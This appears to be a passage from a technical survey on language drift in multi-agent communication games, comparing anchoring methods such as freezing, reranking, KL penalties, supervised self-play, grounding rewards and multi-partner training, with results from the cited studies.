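- **Both agents learn, and only from each other.** If the receiver stays fixed, a sender that changes the meaning of a word on its own usually loses reward.
- **The agents are badly matched at the start.** Before reward training, researchers can compare the receiver's score on human messages with its score on the sender's. Breaking the result down by topic or by word shows where meanings are most likely to change.
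- **A misreading pays.** Researchers can test this by making the executor misread one instruction on purpose, for example by having it build spearmen whenever it receives "swordman". If the win rate goes up, training is likely to push the word in that direction.

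## Anchoring the agents to human text

Two main causes of drift are that the reward changes the weights that produce the wording, and that reward training includes no human text. Anchoring addresses one or both by keeping the sender close to the language it first learned. Researchers have tried four versions in communication games, from strictest to loosest: freezing the whole sender, freezing its language model and training only how it chooses among the model's sentences, penalising KL divergence from a pretrained model, and continuing to train on human text alongside the task. A strict anchor preserves the English but also limits what the sender can learn about the task.

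### Freezing the sender

Freezing the sender prevents it from drifting, but then only the receiver can improve. When Lu and colleagues ran the translation game this way, the German BLEU score rose from 15.68 to 22.02, about five points short of the 27.11 reached when both agents learned. These figures are from the appendix and imply a gain of 6.3 points, whereas the main text gives 5.3.

Freezing does less harm when the sender is already good. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) reran the game with recurrent networks and with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Freezing lowered the German score by 5.2 points with the recurrent networks but by only 2.4 with the transformers, whose English was better from the start.

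Freezing also prevents the speaker from learning anything new that the task requires. Lowe and colleagues found that a speaker frozen after caption training did poorly in self-play, so they tried freezing it at random about half the time. This slightly improved the listener's performance on human captions, but they doubt the gain would carry over to other tasks.

Large language models allow softer versions. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists safeguards against drift that include freezing selected layers and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. One variant of *DICE* (2026), a method for coordinating several language models, keeps every model frozen and learns only how to prompt them.

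### Choosing among a fixed model's sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues let the sender learn what to say while keeping its language fixed. A captioning model, trained only on human captions, generates 20 candidate captions for the target picture. A small network, the reranker, then takes both pictures as input and selects one of the captions. REINFORCE trains only the reranker, so the reward can change which caption the sender picks but not how the captioning model writes.

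They built two rerankers. The product of experts multiplies a learned task score for each caption *s* by the captioning model's own probability:

p(choose *s*) ∝ p_task(*s* | both pictures) × p_caption(*s* | target)^λ.

With λ = 0, only the task score affects the choice among the 20 candidates. With λ = 1, the reranker also favours captions that the captioning model finds likely. The noisy-channel reranker replaces the task score with an estimate of how a listener would react:

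p(choose *s*) ∝ p(target | *s*, both pictures) × p_caption(*s* | target).

Suppose both pictures show Jenny and a bear, but only the target has a tent. "Jenny is scared of the bear" gives the listener a 0.5 chance of picking the target, while "Jenny is near the tent" might give it a 0.95 chance. If the captioning model assigns these captions probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06, the products are 0.050 and 0.057, so the tent caption scores slightly higher. The sender learns its estimate of the listener from the reward alone, without access to the real listener's weights.

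For comparison, Lazaridou and colleagues trained other senders by letting the reward change the captioning model. Some had a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Others trained on human captions and the reward together, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on the caption loss. Each sender trained with a listener that was also learning. The table gives each sender's accuracy on the harder pairs of pictures when paired with the listener from training, the frozen listener that stands in for people, or people. The last column is the messages' log-likelihood under an ordinary language model.

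| Sender | Own listener | Frozen listener | People | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 73% | 78% | −8.63 |
| Reward, no anchor | 82% | 63% | 62% | −442.00 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | −11.75 |
| Reward and captions, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% | −18.08 |
| Reward and captions, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% | −10.68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% | −10.18 |
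| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% | −8.95 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% | −10.02 |
| Human captions, chosen by a rule | 73% | 82% | 87% | – |

People made about 400 judgements per sender, so a gap of less than about six points between two senders could easily be chance.

The KL penalty and the caption loss restored most of the fluency and limited the damage from reward training, but people still understood these senders less well than the plain captioning model, which had never received a reward. The sender with a caption weight of 0.1 scored 94% with its partner but 71% with people, so the agents' own score can be misleading.

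Among the senders using machine-written captions, only the noisy-channel sender did significantly better with people than the captioning model. It came within a point of a rule that picks the human caption sharing the fewest words with the other picture's captions. With its own listener, however, it scored 11 points below the sender with a caption weight of 0.1, so task score alone would have made it look like one of the worst options.

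The comparison isn't entirely fair to the KL penalty. Lazaridou and colleagues found it hard to extend the pretrained captioning model to a second picture, so the sender with the KL penalty was given only the target. It could learn which kinds of caption tend to help, but not which caption would help with a particular pair. The rerankers were given both pictures, which must account for some of their advantage.

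Reranking has two weaknesses. The captioning model makes mistakes, and the reward can favour a false caption if the listener has learned to interpret it. For example, the product-of-experts sender with λ = 0 wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for "ground". A reranker also can't choose a sentence that isn't among the candidates. If a fraction *q* of the model's captions are suitable, the chance that at least one of 20 is suitable is 1 − (1 − *q*)^20. That is 99% when one caption in five is suitable, but only 18% when one in a hundred is. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with general language models, whose samples may not fit the situation.

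They also retrained four of the senders with the frozen listener supplying the reward, so that the two agents couldn't agree on new meanings. Accuracy with people rose from 69% to 75% for the sender with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the product of experts with λ = 0. It barely changed for the noisy channel (86% to 87%) and fell from 71% to 68% for the sender with a caption weight of 0.1. If this test also used 400 judgements per sender, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance alone could produce. A frozen listener can still mislead the sender, because some messages work on it but not on people. The sender with a caption weight of 0.1 scored 80% with the frozen listener, 12 points more than with people.

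### Penalising KL divergence

A KL penalty allows every weight to change but charges the sender for messages that a reference model finds less likely than the sender does. The usual form subtracts the penalty from the reward:

R′ = R − β ln [p_sender(m | o) / p_reference(m | o)].

If the sender assigns a message ten times the probability that the reference model does, the penalty is β ln 10, or about 2.3β. The log of this probability ratio, averaged over the sender's own messages, is KL(sender‖reference). The method requires a saved model trained on human text, but no human text during reward training.

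Results in the translation game were disappointing. Noukhovitch and colleagues' transformer sender fell from 36.2 to 29.6 BLEU in English without an anchor, and to 30.8 with a KL penalty. The penalty cost no German, but it prevented less than a fifth of the loss. Lu and colleagues' version was worse than no anchor at all, in both German and English. They explain this by splitting the divergence into two parts:

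KL(sender‖reference) = average NLL of the messages under the reference − entropy of the sender.

In the earlier bargaining example, where the rewarded agent wrote "book" 98% of the time, the penalty is 0.71 − 0.11 = 0.60. The sender can reduce it by writing more likely English or by choosing its words more randomly. Lu and colleagues blame the added randomness. When they dropped the entropy term and kept only a reward for likely English, both scores were better than those of the unprotected agents. They show results for only one penalty strength, β = 0.1, and report that other values did no better.

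The choice of reference may also matter. Both translation experiments used a language model trained only on English text. Unlike a frozen copy of the original sender, this model does not take the French sentence as input.

A KL penalty also resists improvements. During reward training, Noukhovitch and colleagues' senders first got better at English captions, probably because they were adapting from talks to captions, and then got worse. A strong penalty would oppose both changes. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports the same limitation in large models trained by imitation, where the penalty pulled a model back towards its starting point whether the change was harmful or beneficial.

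### Supervised self-play

Lowe and colleagues introduced the name supervised self-play (S2P) for any method that combines task training between agents with training on human examples. In its commonest form, each update minimises a weighted sum:

loss = task loss + α × cross-entropy on human text.

The cross-entropy is RealNLL calculated on the training text, so S2P reduces KL(human‖sender), which is Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift. The usual penalty instead reduces KL(sender‖reference).

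The bargaining example, in which people write "book" half the time, shows the difference. Suppose that the reward is 1 for "book" and 0 for anything else, and let *q* be the probability that the agent writes "book". Leaving out constants, S2P maximises

*q* + α [0.5 ln *q* + 0.5 ln(1 − *q*)],

while the KL penalty leads to *q*/(1 − *q*) = e^(1/β). The table gives the resulting values of *q*.

| Weight (α or β) | S2P | KL penalty |
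|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The two methods give matching results when the weight is heavy, but with a light weight S2P still leaves almost 5% of the probability for "hat" and "ball", while the KL penalty nearly eliminates them. This is because S2P's loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that people use approaches zero. S2P protects only the words and situations in the human text, which in the translation game came from talks rather than captions.

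Lu and colleagues trained the translation agents with three values of α. Before reward training, the agents scored 15.68 for German, 29.39 for English, 2.49 for NLL and 21.9% for image retrieval.

| α | German | English | NLL | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |

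At α = 0.1, German gained 11.8 points but English lost 10. Raising the weight to 1 or 5 preserved the English, but German scored 0.9 points lower at α = 1 and 3.6 points lower at α = 5 than with seeded iterated learning (SIL), Lu and colleagues' own remedy.

Lu and colleagues conclude that S2P has a built-in trade-off between the two scores, but their figures support this only for α between 1 and 5, where English rose by 1.1 points and German fell by 2.7. Increasing α from 0.1 to 1 raised English by more than 10 points and lowered German by less than 0.1, so 0.1 was a bad setting. Even at α = 5, German was 2.6 points higher than with a frozen sender.

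Results with human readers were more mixed. When they could see the French sentence, they preferred the S2P sender's English to the original sender's 60% of the time, which could be due to chance. When they saw only the English, they preferred the original sender's 69% of the time. For a sentence about a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the original sender wrote "a man making the meets on a black slick of a black slick", and the S2P sender wrote "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". S2P recovered the grill but lost the reference to cooking meat.

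### Why S2P collapses late in training

The figures in the α comparison come from the point in each run where the German score was highest, so they don't show what happened later. In their follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues trained the agents for 200,000 steps. S2P kept the English score high for most of that time, but the score collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps.

To find out why, they compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the sender's weights. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With α = 0.5, the cosine stayed around zero early in training and began to turn negative when the English collapsed.

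A short calculation shows why this could be harmful. Let g_T be the gradient of the task loss and g_S the gradient of the loss on human text. A training step of size ε changes the weights by −ε(g_T + αg_S), and so changes the loss on human text by approximately

−ε(g_T · g_S + α|g_S|²).

If the gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero and the task doesn't interfere with the English. If they conflict, the task undoes part of the supervised update, and the loss on human text rises overall once their cosine drops below −α|g_S|/|g_T|.

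A larger α lowers this threshold, so the sender can withstand more conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The threshold also depends on the lengths of the gradients, and g_S shrinks as the sender learns the human text. If g_S is a tenth as long as g_T, a cosine below −0.1 reverses the supervised training at α = 1, and a cosine below −0.5 reverses it at α = 5. These lengths are invented because Lu and colleagues report only the cosine.

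This fits what Lu and colleagues saw when they raised α. They report in the main text that a larger value only delayed the collapse and lowered the task score. In the caption for the same experiment, they are less definite and say that a larger value might remove the collapse but hurt task performance.

They suspect that the conflict arises because talks and captions use words with different frequencies. If so, a larger α makes the sender fit the talks more closely but teaches it nothing about how people write captions. Replacing the talks with human captions would test this directly.

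The evidence for gradient conflict is only a correlation, and Lu and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unclear. Opposed gradients are also normal when two losses reach a compromise, because when their weighted sum can't improve further, g_T = −αg_S and the cosine is exactly −1. A negative cosine alone therefore doesn't explain why the English collapsed instead of settling at a slightly lower level. However, when Lu and colleagues combined S2P with SIL, the cosine didn't turn negative and the English didn't collapse.

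### Human examples first

Human examples are often scarce, so it matters when the agents see them. Lowe and colleagues tested the timing in the object game, with 60 words, and in a picture game, where the agents had 10,000 English captions in total. They measured how well a listener understood a fluent speaker of the target language. In both games, the listener did best when the agents trained on all the human examples before any self-play.

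A smaller experiment shows why. The agents had ten words for ten values of one property, and human examples covered only some of the words. When the agents saw the examples first, they kept those meanings, and self-play then gave meanings to the remaining words, since each had to stand for a different value. When self-play came first, the agents invented a complete code, and the human examples later overwrote part of it. For example, suppose self-play made word 7 mean "red", and the human examples then taught that word 1 means "red" without giving word 7 a new meaning. Both words would then mean "red", and the value that word 1 used to stand for would have no word.

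Even well-structured artificial languages were a poor starting point. Lowe and colleagues constructed 50 with exactly the same structure as the target language and trained an agent on all of them. That agent still needed about three times as many human examples as one trained on populations that had seen human examples first.

But human examples at the start weren't enough. In the picture game, agents that trained on captions and then only on the reward did much worse than agents that kept returning to the captions. The alternating schedules performed similarly, whether they switched between blocks of each kind of training or picked one at random for each update.

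With either 1,000 or 10,000 human captions, S2P also produced a better listener than training on the captions alone. Lowe and colleagues compare self-play to regularisation, because self-play rules out interpretations of the examples that would fail at the task. They used a vocabulary of only 100 words in the picture game and did no pretraining on general text, so large pretrained models may gain less from self-play.

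### What each option costs

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared most of these options in one set-up. They also added Elastic Reset, a form of anchoring that keeps a running average of the sender's weights during training. Every 23,000 updates, the average replaces the sender's current weights, and a new average starts from the original pretrained weights. The table gives BLEU scores after reward training for their transformers (T) and recurrent networks (R).

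| Method | German (T) | English (T) | German (R) | English (R) | Human text needed during reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 23.8 | 36.2 | 18.0 | 32.6 | – |
| No anchor | 33.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 30.0 | None |
| Frozen sender | 30.8 | 36.3 | 25.1 | 32.6 | None |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 31.5 | None, but a language model trained on English |
| S2P | 32.2 | 35.2 | 28.5 | 32.9 | French sentences with English translations |
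| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 | None, but the original weights |

S2P lowered the German score by 1.0 point with transformers and 1.8 with recurrent networks, and it kept nearly all of the English. These runs lasted only 50,000 updates, too short to show a collapse like the one Lu and colleagues saw after 150,000 steps, although step counts from different set-ups aren't directly comparable. S2P is also slower. Lu and colleagues needed 24 hours to run 200,000 steps with S2P and 17 hours without an anchor.

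Elastic Reset had the best combination of scores. Its final result is somewhat inflated because the last reset came only about 4,000 updates before the end, leaving the sender little time to drift again. But after the first reset, the German score recovered within 5,000 updates and the English score didn't fall back to its previous low. Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write technical answers that people would like. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8% with a KL penalty alone, but stayed at 11.0% when they added resets.

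Reranking has no comparable figures, because none of these researchers tried it in the translation game. The method needs human text only to train the language model, and that text doesn't have to come from the task. Its main drawback is computing time, since the sender has to produce 20 candidates for every message.

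## Grounding messages outside the text

Anchoring keeps a sender close to human English, but a sentence can be acceptable English and still fail to describe the input. The S2P sender, for example, produced "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". Lu and colleagues attribute such errors partly to weak pretraining and partly to a lack of grounding, since nothing in training connected the message to the scene.

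Current vision-language models, which write about pictures, make a related mistake. *Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) traces many of their false descriptions to single words. The model picks a word that sounds plausible after the preceding text, although a word that fits the picture may still be among its top candidates. (The drift in that title happens within one answer, not over the course of training.)

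### Two additions to the reward

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the reward in the translation game. The first is a language-model reward, which pays the sender for messages *m* that a separate model of English finds likely:

R = log p_receiver(German | m) + β_LM log p_LM(m).

The second is a grounding reward. The sentences in the game are captions of photographs, so an image-retrieval model can score how well each message fits its picture:

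R = log p_receiver(German | m) + β_LM log p_LM(m) + β_G log p_G(picture | m).

The weights β set the strength of each term. Neither agent sees the photograph, and the retrieval model isn't trained with them, so it can't adapt to new meanings they give to words.

Lee and colleagues' example of "2 elephants and 1 lion" shows the difference. Suppose the receiver has learned to interpret three possible messages equally well. The scores below are invented and use β_LM = 1 and β_G = 2.

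| Message | Receiver | English | Picture | Total without picture | Total with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "floopy globber" | −5 | −40 | −3 | −45 | −51 |
| "democracy is a political system" | −5 | −12 | −3 | −17 | −23 |
| "a pair of elephants and a large feline" | −5 | −16 | −0.1 | −21 | −21.2 |

The task reward doesn't distinguish between the messages. The language-model reward favours the sentence about democracy, and only the picture makes the elephants win.

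The language-model reward is the KL penalty without its entropy term. On its own, it is highest when the sender writes the most probable English sentence for every input. Lee and colleagues also tried giving this reward after each word, which worked worse. They suspect that the sender learned to maximize this frequent reward at the expense of the task reward, which arrives only once per message.

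### How much each term helped

Lee and colleagues compared language models trained on WikiText103 (Wikipedia articles), on two collections of image captions, and on all three together. The table gives average BLEU scores over three runs, without and with the grounding reward.

| Language model in the reward | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 → 14.20 | 24.51 → 26.23 |
| WikiText103 | 21.63 → 23.65 | 26.88 → 27.87 |
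| MS COCO captions | 25.05 → 26.24 | 27.66 → 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 → 25.99 | 27.60 → 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 → 24.75 | 27.67 → 28.08 |

Most of the recovery came from the language model. Reward training without a language model or grounding lowered the sender's English BLEU score by 14.8 points. Adding the WikiText103 language model restored 9.3 of those points, and adding grounding as well restored another 2.0. Grounding alone restored only 1.8. Lee and colleagues point out that BLEU mainly measures surface form, so it may understate grounding's effect.

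The kind of text mattered more than grounding in pictures. The model trained only on MS COCO captions, without grounding, gave better English (25.05) than the model trained on all three collections with grounding (24.75). So if suitable human text is available, a language model trained on it is the first thing to try.

Both terms also improved the German. The best score was 28.08, which is 3.6 points above the unprotected agents' score and 2.7 below the 30.73 of a similar network trained to translate French directly into German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms narrow the range of languages the agents have to search. This may matter most with REINFORCE, whose gradient estimates are noisy. Lu and colleagues' unprotected agents, trained with the straight-through estimator, reached 27.11, although other differences between the experiments could also explain their score.

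The gain from grounding is small enough to require careful interpretation. With three runs per condition, none of the five increases in English exceeds two standard errors. Lee and colleagues report that all five are statistically significant (p < 0.02), but their test compares sentences from one run per condition, chosen for its median German score. This shows that those two senders differ, but it doesn't establish that retraining would give the same result. It is more convincing that all five comparisons favour grounding, which would happen only about 3% of the time if grounding had no effect.

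Grounding still added 1.1 points when the language model had also been trained on Flickr30k, the collection of captioned photographs used to train the retrieval model. This suggests that the pictures contributed to the gain, not just the additional human captions.

### Where the meaning improved

Without grounding, the language-model reward produced slightly more probable English, but the messages matched the human English less well. The table shows which kinds of words were missing, giving the percentage of human-written words of each kind that the sender also produced.

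| Kind of word | Unprotected | Language model | Language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The language model restored the grammatical words but hardly helped with nouns and verbs, and it made the sender drop a third of the adjectives it had been getting right. Grounding restored the adjectives and helped most with verbs. Lee and colleagues counted these words in translated talks, which have no pictures, so grounding also helped with text other than captions.

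The caption about the old man in a black jacket shows the same pattern. With only the language-model reward, the sender wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German also omitted the colour. The grounded sender wrote "an old man in a black jacket".

Word frequencies also shifted. The unprotected sender used the most common words too rarely, perhaps because they do little to distinguish one caption from another. With the language-model reward, the sender used them too often and added quotation marks throughout the captions, where people seldom use them. The number of different words and word pieces across all captions fell from 2,867 before reward training to 2,438, and grounding raised it only to 2,550. Still, the grounded sender's overall word frequencies were the closest to the original. Lee and colleagues also found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in its messages,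 while a few remained with the language model alone.

### How a sender can exploit the picture score

A retrieval model can rank a wrong caption above a correct one. Shi, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples*, tested VSE++, the type of model that supplied Lee and colleagues' grounding reward. Given a picture and 5,000 captions, it ranked a correct caption first 55.7% of the time. The rate fell to 35.6% when the researchers added 300 altered captions for each picture. These had a wrong noun, number or relation, such as "A cat feeding a person with a banana" where the person was feeding the cat.

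Such a model would often fully reward a sender that gave the wrong number of elephants. Training on altered captions made the model much more robust, and its score fell only from 50.2% to 47.4%, but the test used the same kinds of alteration as the training.

Reward training can also expose errors that nobody put into a test. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) started with a captioning model trained on human captions, then rewarded it only for a high score from CLIP, a network that measures how well text matches an image. After this training, CLIP could pick the right picture from the model's caption 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a human caption. But BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 32.5 to 6.2, and one caption for a picture of parked aircraft ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". *Fluent and Accurate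 Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) likewise finds that training on the CLIP score alone raises that score while other measures of caption quality fall sharply.

Some of the fall in BLEU was harmless, because the rewarded captions contained true details that the human ones left out. The repetition was harmful, so the researchers reduced it by adding a second reward, for grammar. They trained part of CLIP to distinguish human captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words. With this reward, BLEU recovered to 16.9 and retrieval was still 35.8%. Human judges preferred the resulting captions to those of the original captioning model by 49.0% to 41.8%, with the rest tied.

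Once retrieval is part of the reward, a high score from the same retrieval model is no longer good evidence against semantic drift. A different retrieval model, or preferably people, should check for drift.

Another approach rewards the model for using the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a reasoning model trained with RLVR on questions about images, and attributed 67% to misreading the image. Their method compares the probability of the model's response given the full image with its probability when much of the image is hidden, and rewards a large difference. This reduced perception errors by 30.5%. However, a false description can depend on the image as strongly as a true one. The difference also has no upper limit, so the model can inflate it until performance collapses. Wang and colleagues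 needed a penalty on randomness to keep training stable.

### Dialog without Dialog

Including pictures in a task doesn't by itself ground the messages. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017), agents discussed objects in images, and language drift was still the main problem after the researchers changed the reward to reduce it.

*Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) separates what to ask from how to ask it in a similar game. An answerer secretly picks one image from a pool, and a questioner asks about it for several rounds, then guesses the image. The questioner first learns from single questions that people wrote about pairs of similar images. It never sees a human dialogue, and its later reward depends only on its guess.

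The questioner has a planner, which decides what to ask, and a speaker, which writes the question. They are connected only by a code of 128 symbols, each with four possible values. During pretraining, the speaker learns to reconstruct human questions from this code, while a KL penalty discourages the code from carrying unnecessary information. The speaker is then frozen. The planner chooses the content before the speaker writes anything, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues' rerankers choose among finished sentences.

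The table compares this design with the same questioner before reward training and with an ordinary questioner, which has no such code and keeps training its speaker. Each cell gives the share of correct guesses, followed by the perplexity of the questions under a model of human questions.

| Game | Before reward training | Ordinary design | Separate planner and speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 everyday photographs, 5 rounds | 64%, 2.64 | 86%, 16.95 | 95%, 2.69 |
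| 9 everyday photographs, 9 rounds | 18%, 2.72 | 78%, 40.66 | 53%, 2.55 |
| 9 animal photographs, 9 rounds | 47%, 2.49 | 48%, 12.56 | 74%, 2.41 |
| 9 bird photographs, 9 rounds | 36%, 2.56 | 38%, 20.92 | 74%, 2.47 |

The separated design kept its English in every game. It also guessed better in all but the one with nine everyday photographs, where the drifting questioner scored 25 points higher.

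Freezing the answerer throughout didn't prevent drift. The questioner could still learn which strange questions drew useful answers, because it also learned how to interpret the replies. Cogswell and colleagues note that the answerer often makes mistakes, and that even its useful answers don't always make sense to a person.

When people replaced the answerer, the separated design guessed correctly in 69.39% of games, the ordinary one in 44.90%, and the questioner without reward training in 22.92%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 49 games each. If so, the separated design's lead over the ordinary one is about 2.5 standard errors. People also found the separated design's questions easier to understand than the ordinary design's (49.4% to 17.9%) and more relevant to the images (47.8% to 30.2%). They rated it about the same as the questioner without reward training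 on both measures.

In ablation tests, letting the speaker learn instead of freezing it barely changed the automatic scores, although the questions looked somewhat less understandable. Cogswell and colleagues consider the pretraining loss the most important part of the design. In a version with a continuous code, adding the KL penalty lowered perplexity from 4.27 to 2.45, but the questions' relevance to the images, as scored by the answerer, also fell from 0.83 to 0.66. With the discrete code, relevance was 0.89. The penalty seems to have kept the questions fluent, while the discrete code helped keep them relevant to the images.

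Most of the improvement in accuracy came from better use of the answers. Averaged over all the games, accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, but it still reached 78% when an unchanged copy of the pretrained questioner asked the questions. The questions may have stayed in English partly because the reward changed them so little.

### Grounding without a picture

A picture is only one kind of evidence about what a message should convey. Let *x* be any independent record of that content. The grounding reward then becomes

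β log p_reader(x | m),

where the reader is a model that learned from human messages and stays fixed. Several kinds of record could take the place of the picture:

- **The source text.** In the translation game, a fixed English-to-French model could score how well the original French can be recovered from the English message. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.
- **The state of the world.** A game engine knows where each unit is, and a booking system knows the date and destination. A fixed reader can try to recover these facts from the message.
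- **The action that follows.** In the negotiation game, a program could compare the division an agent announces with the one it finally enters. In MiniRTS, it could check whether the executor builds the unit that the instruction names. Such checks target functional drift, which a picture can't reveal.
- **A checkable step.** In mathematics or programming, a program can test some intermediate claims directly.

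*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes natural language as a source of meaning in its own right, which agents can learn through supervised objectives alongside the task reward. The agents learn to produce and understand descriptions of what they observe, in a language that people defined. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), these agents worked better with new partners and with people than agents that had invented their own code.

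These checks cover only what the record contains. A photograph can confirm that a jacket is black, but not a price, a promise or a reason, and a booking record can't be used to check the tone of a reply. The sender can still change whatever the record leaves out, so grounding still needs a language model or human text to keep the rest of the message from drifting.

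## Training with many partners and many tasks

A picture or a booking record can be used to check only the part of a message that it covers. Training with several partners discourages drift in the whole message and needs no extra data. Every partner knows English from the start, but a private code works reliably only after all of them have learned it. Suppose a sender has started to write "punk" for "child". With a single receiver, this doesn't lower the reward once the receiver has learned the new meaning. But if the sender has three receivers and only one has learned it, "punk" fails with the other two, while "child" still works with all three.

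This argument depends on the partners being different. If they all learn from the same sender, they may all learn "punk".

### Three partners instead of one

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues tested the idea in a guessing game about photographs (*Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, 2018). The answerer sees a photograph. The questioner sees only its caption, asks ten questions, and updates its estimate of what the photograph contains after each answer. Both agents earn a reward when the estimate becomes more accurate.

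The agents first learned to imitate human dialogues. The reward then gradually replaced imitation, starting with only the last of the ten rounds and eventually covering all ten. A single pair of agents still drifted, producing exchanges such as "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", answered by "you couldn't be late teens, his". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the agents were packing as much information as possible into each sentence.

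They then trained one questioner with three answerers and, separately, three questioners with one answerer. In each setup, the three began as copies of the same pretrained agent. For each batch of photographs, the program picked one of the three at random, and only that agent and its partner played and learned.

The table compares these groups with the single pair and with agents that had only imitated people. For the automatic score, the answerer ranks 100 possible answers to a human question, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the human answer's rank. The other columns come from 61 people who ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4 on dialogues about 102 photographs.

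| Training | Automatic score | Question relevance | Question grammar | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.610 | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 0.459 | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 0.601 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 0.590 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

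The groups recovered about nine tenths of the automatic score that the single pair had lost, and people ranked the groups' English about as high as the imitation agents'. The groups also kept the benefit of the reward. As the dialogue went on, the imitation agents' guesses got worse, while the guesses of all the rewarded agents held steady.

Part of the improvement may have come from slower learning. All the rewarded systems trained for the same time, so each of the three copies received only about a third of the updates. Slower learning can't be the whole explanation, because the lone questioner received as many updates as the questioner in the single pair, and people ranked its questions much better (2.20 versus 3.57 for relevance, where lower is better). But its partners each learned at a third of the usual speed, which made them a little like frozen partners. To separate the effect of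 variety from that of learning speed, researchers could train a single pair in which one agent skips two of every three updates.

Training also stopped around when the last human rounds disappeared, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group would keep its English through a long period of training on reward alone. The judges only read the dialogues, and functional drift would have shown up more clearly if the judges had played the game with the agents.

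### Two instructors with opposed tasks

Partners can also differ in what they need to say. Jacob and colleagues analyse this case by adding a second task to their two-message game. In the original task, the executor should press red for a triangle and blue for a square. The second task reverses the colours. Instructor A plays the original task and instructor B the reversed one, but they share an executor, which sees only the message.

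Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that each instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. In ordinary English, θ_A should be 1 and θ_B should be 0. As before, θ_E is the probability that the executor presses the button that the message names. The total expected reward is

J = [θ_A θ_E + (1 − θ_A)(1 − θ_E)] + [θ_B(1 − θ_E) + (1 − θ_B)θ_E].

On the same time scale as in the single-task game, the parameters change at the rates

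dθ_A/dt = θ_E − ½, dθ_B/dt = ½ − θ_E and dθ_E/dt = θ_A − θ_B.

If the instructors start with the same habits, θ_A − θ_B is zero and their effects on the executor cancel. An executor that starts above ½ raises θ_A and lowers θ_B, so both instructors move towards English. θ_A − θ_B then becomes positive, and the executor becomes more obedient too. Proposition 2 of the paper states that if the instructors start out identical and the executor starts above ½, semantic drift doesn't occur, however badly the instructors begin.

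In the single-task game, an executor at 0.7 and an instructor at 0.2 ended with the meanings reversed. With two instructors that both start at 0.2, the outcome is different:

| Training time | θ_A | θ_B | θ_E | Reward, original task | Reward, reversed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
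| 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the single-task game, the executor was pressing buttons at random by about time 0.80. Here it has reached 0.85. The same bad habit makes instructor A wrong 80% of the time and instructor B right 80% of the time, so B keeps the executor close to English while A learns.

The identical start is therefore a strong assumption. The same equations show that the meaning reverses if θ_B − θ_A starts above √2(θ_E − ½), which is 0.28 when θ_E is 0.7. For example, it reverses if θ_A starts at 0.2 and θ_B at 0.6, so that A sends the right message 20% of the time and B 40%.

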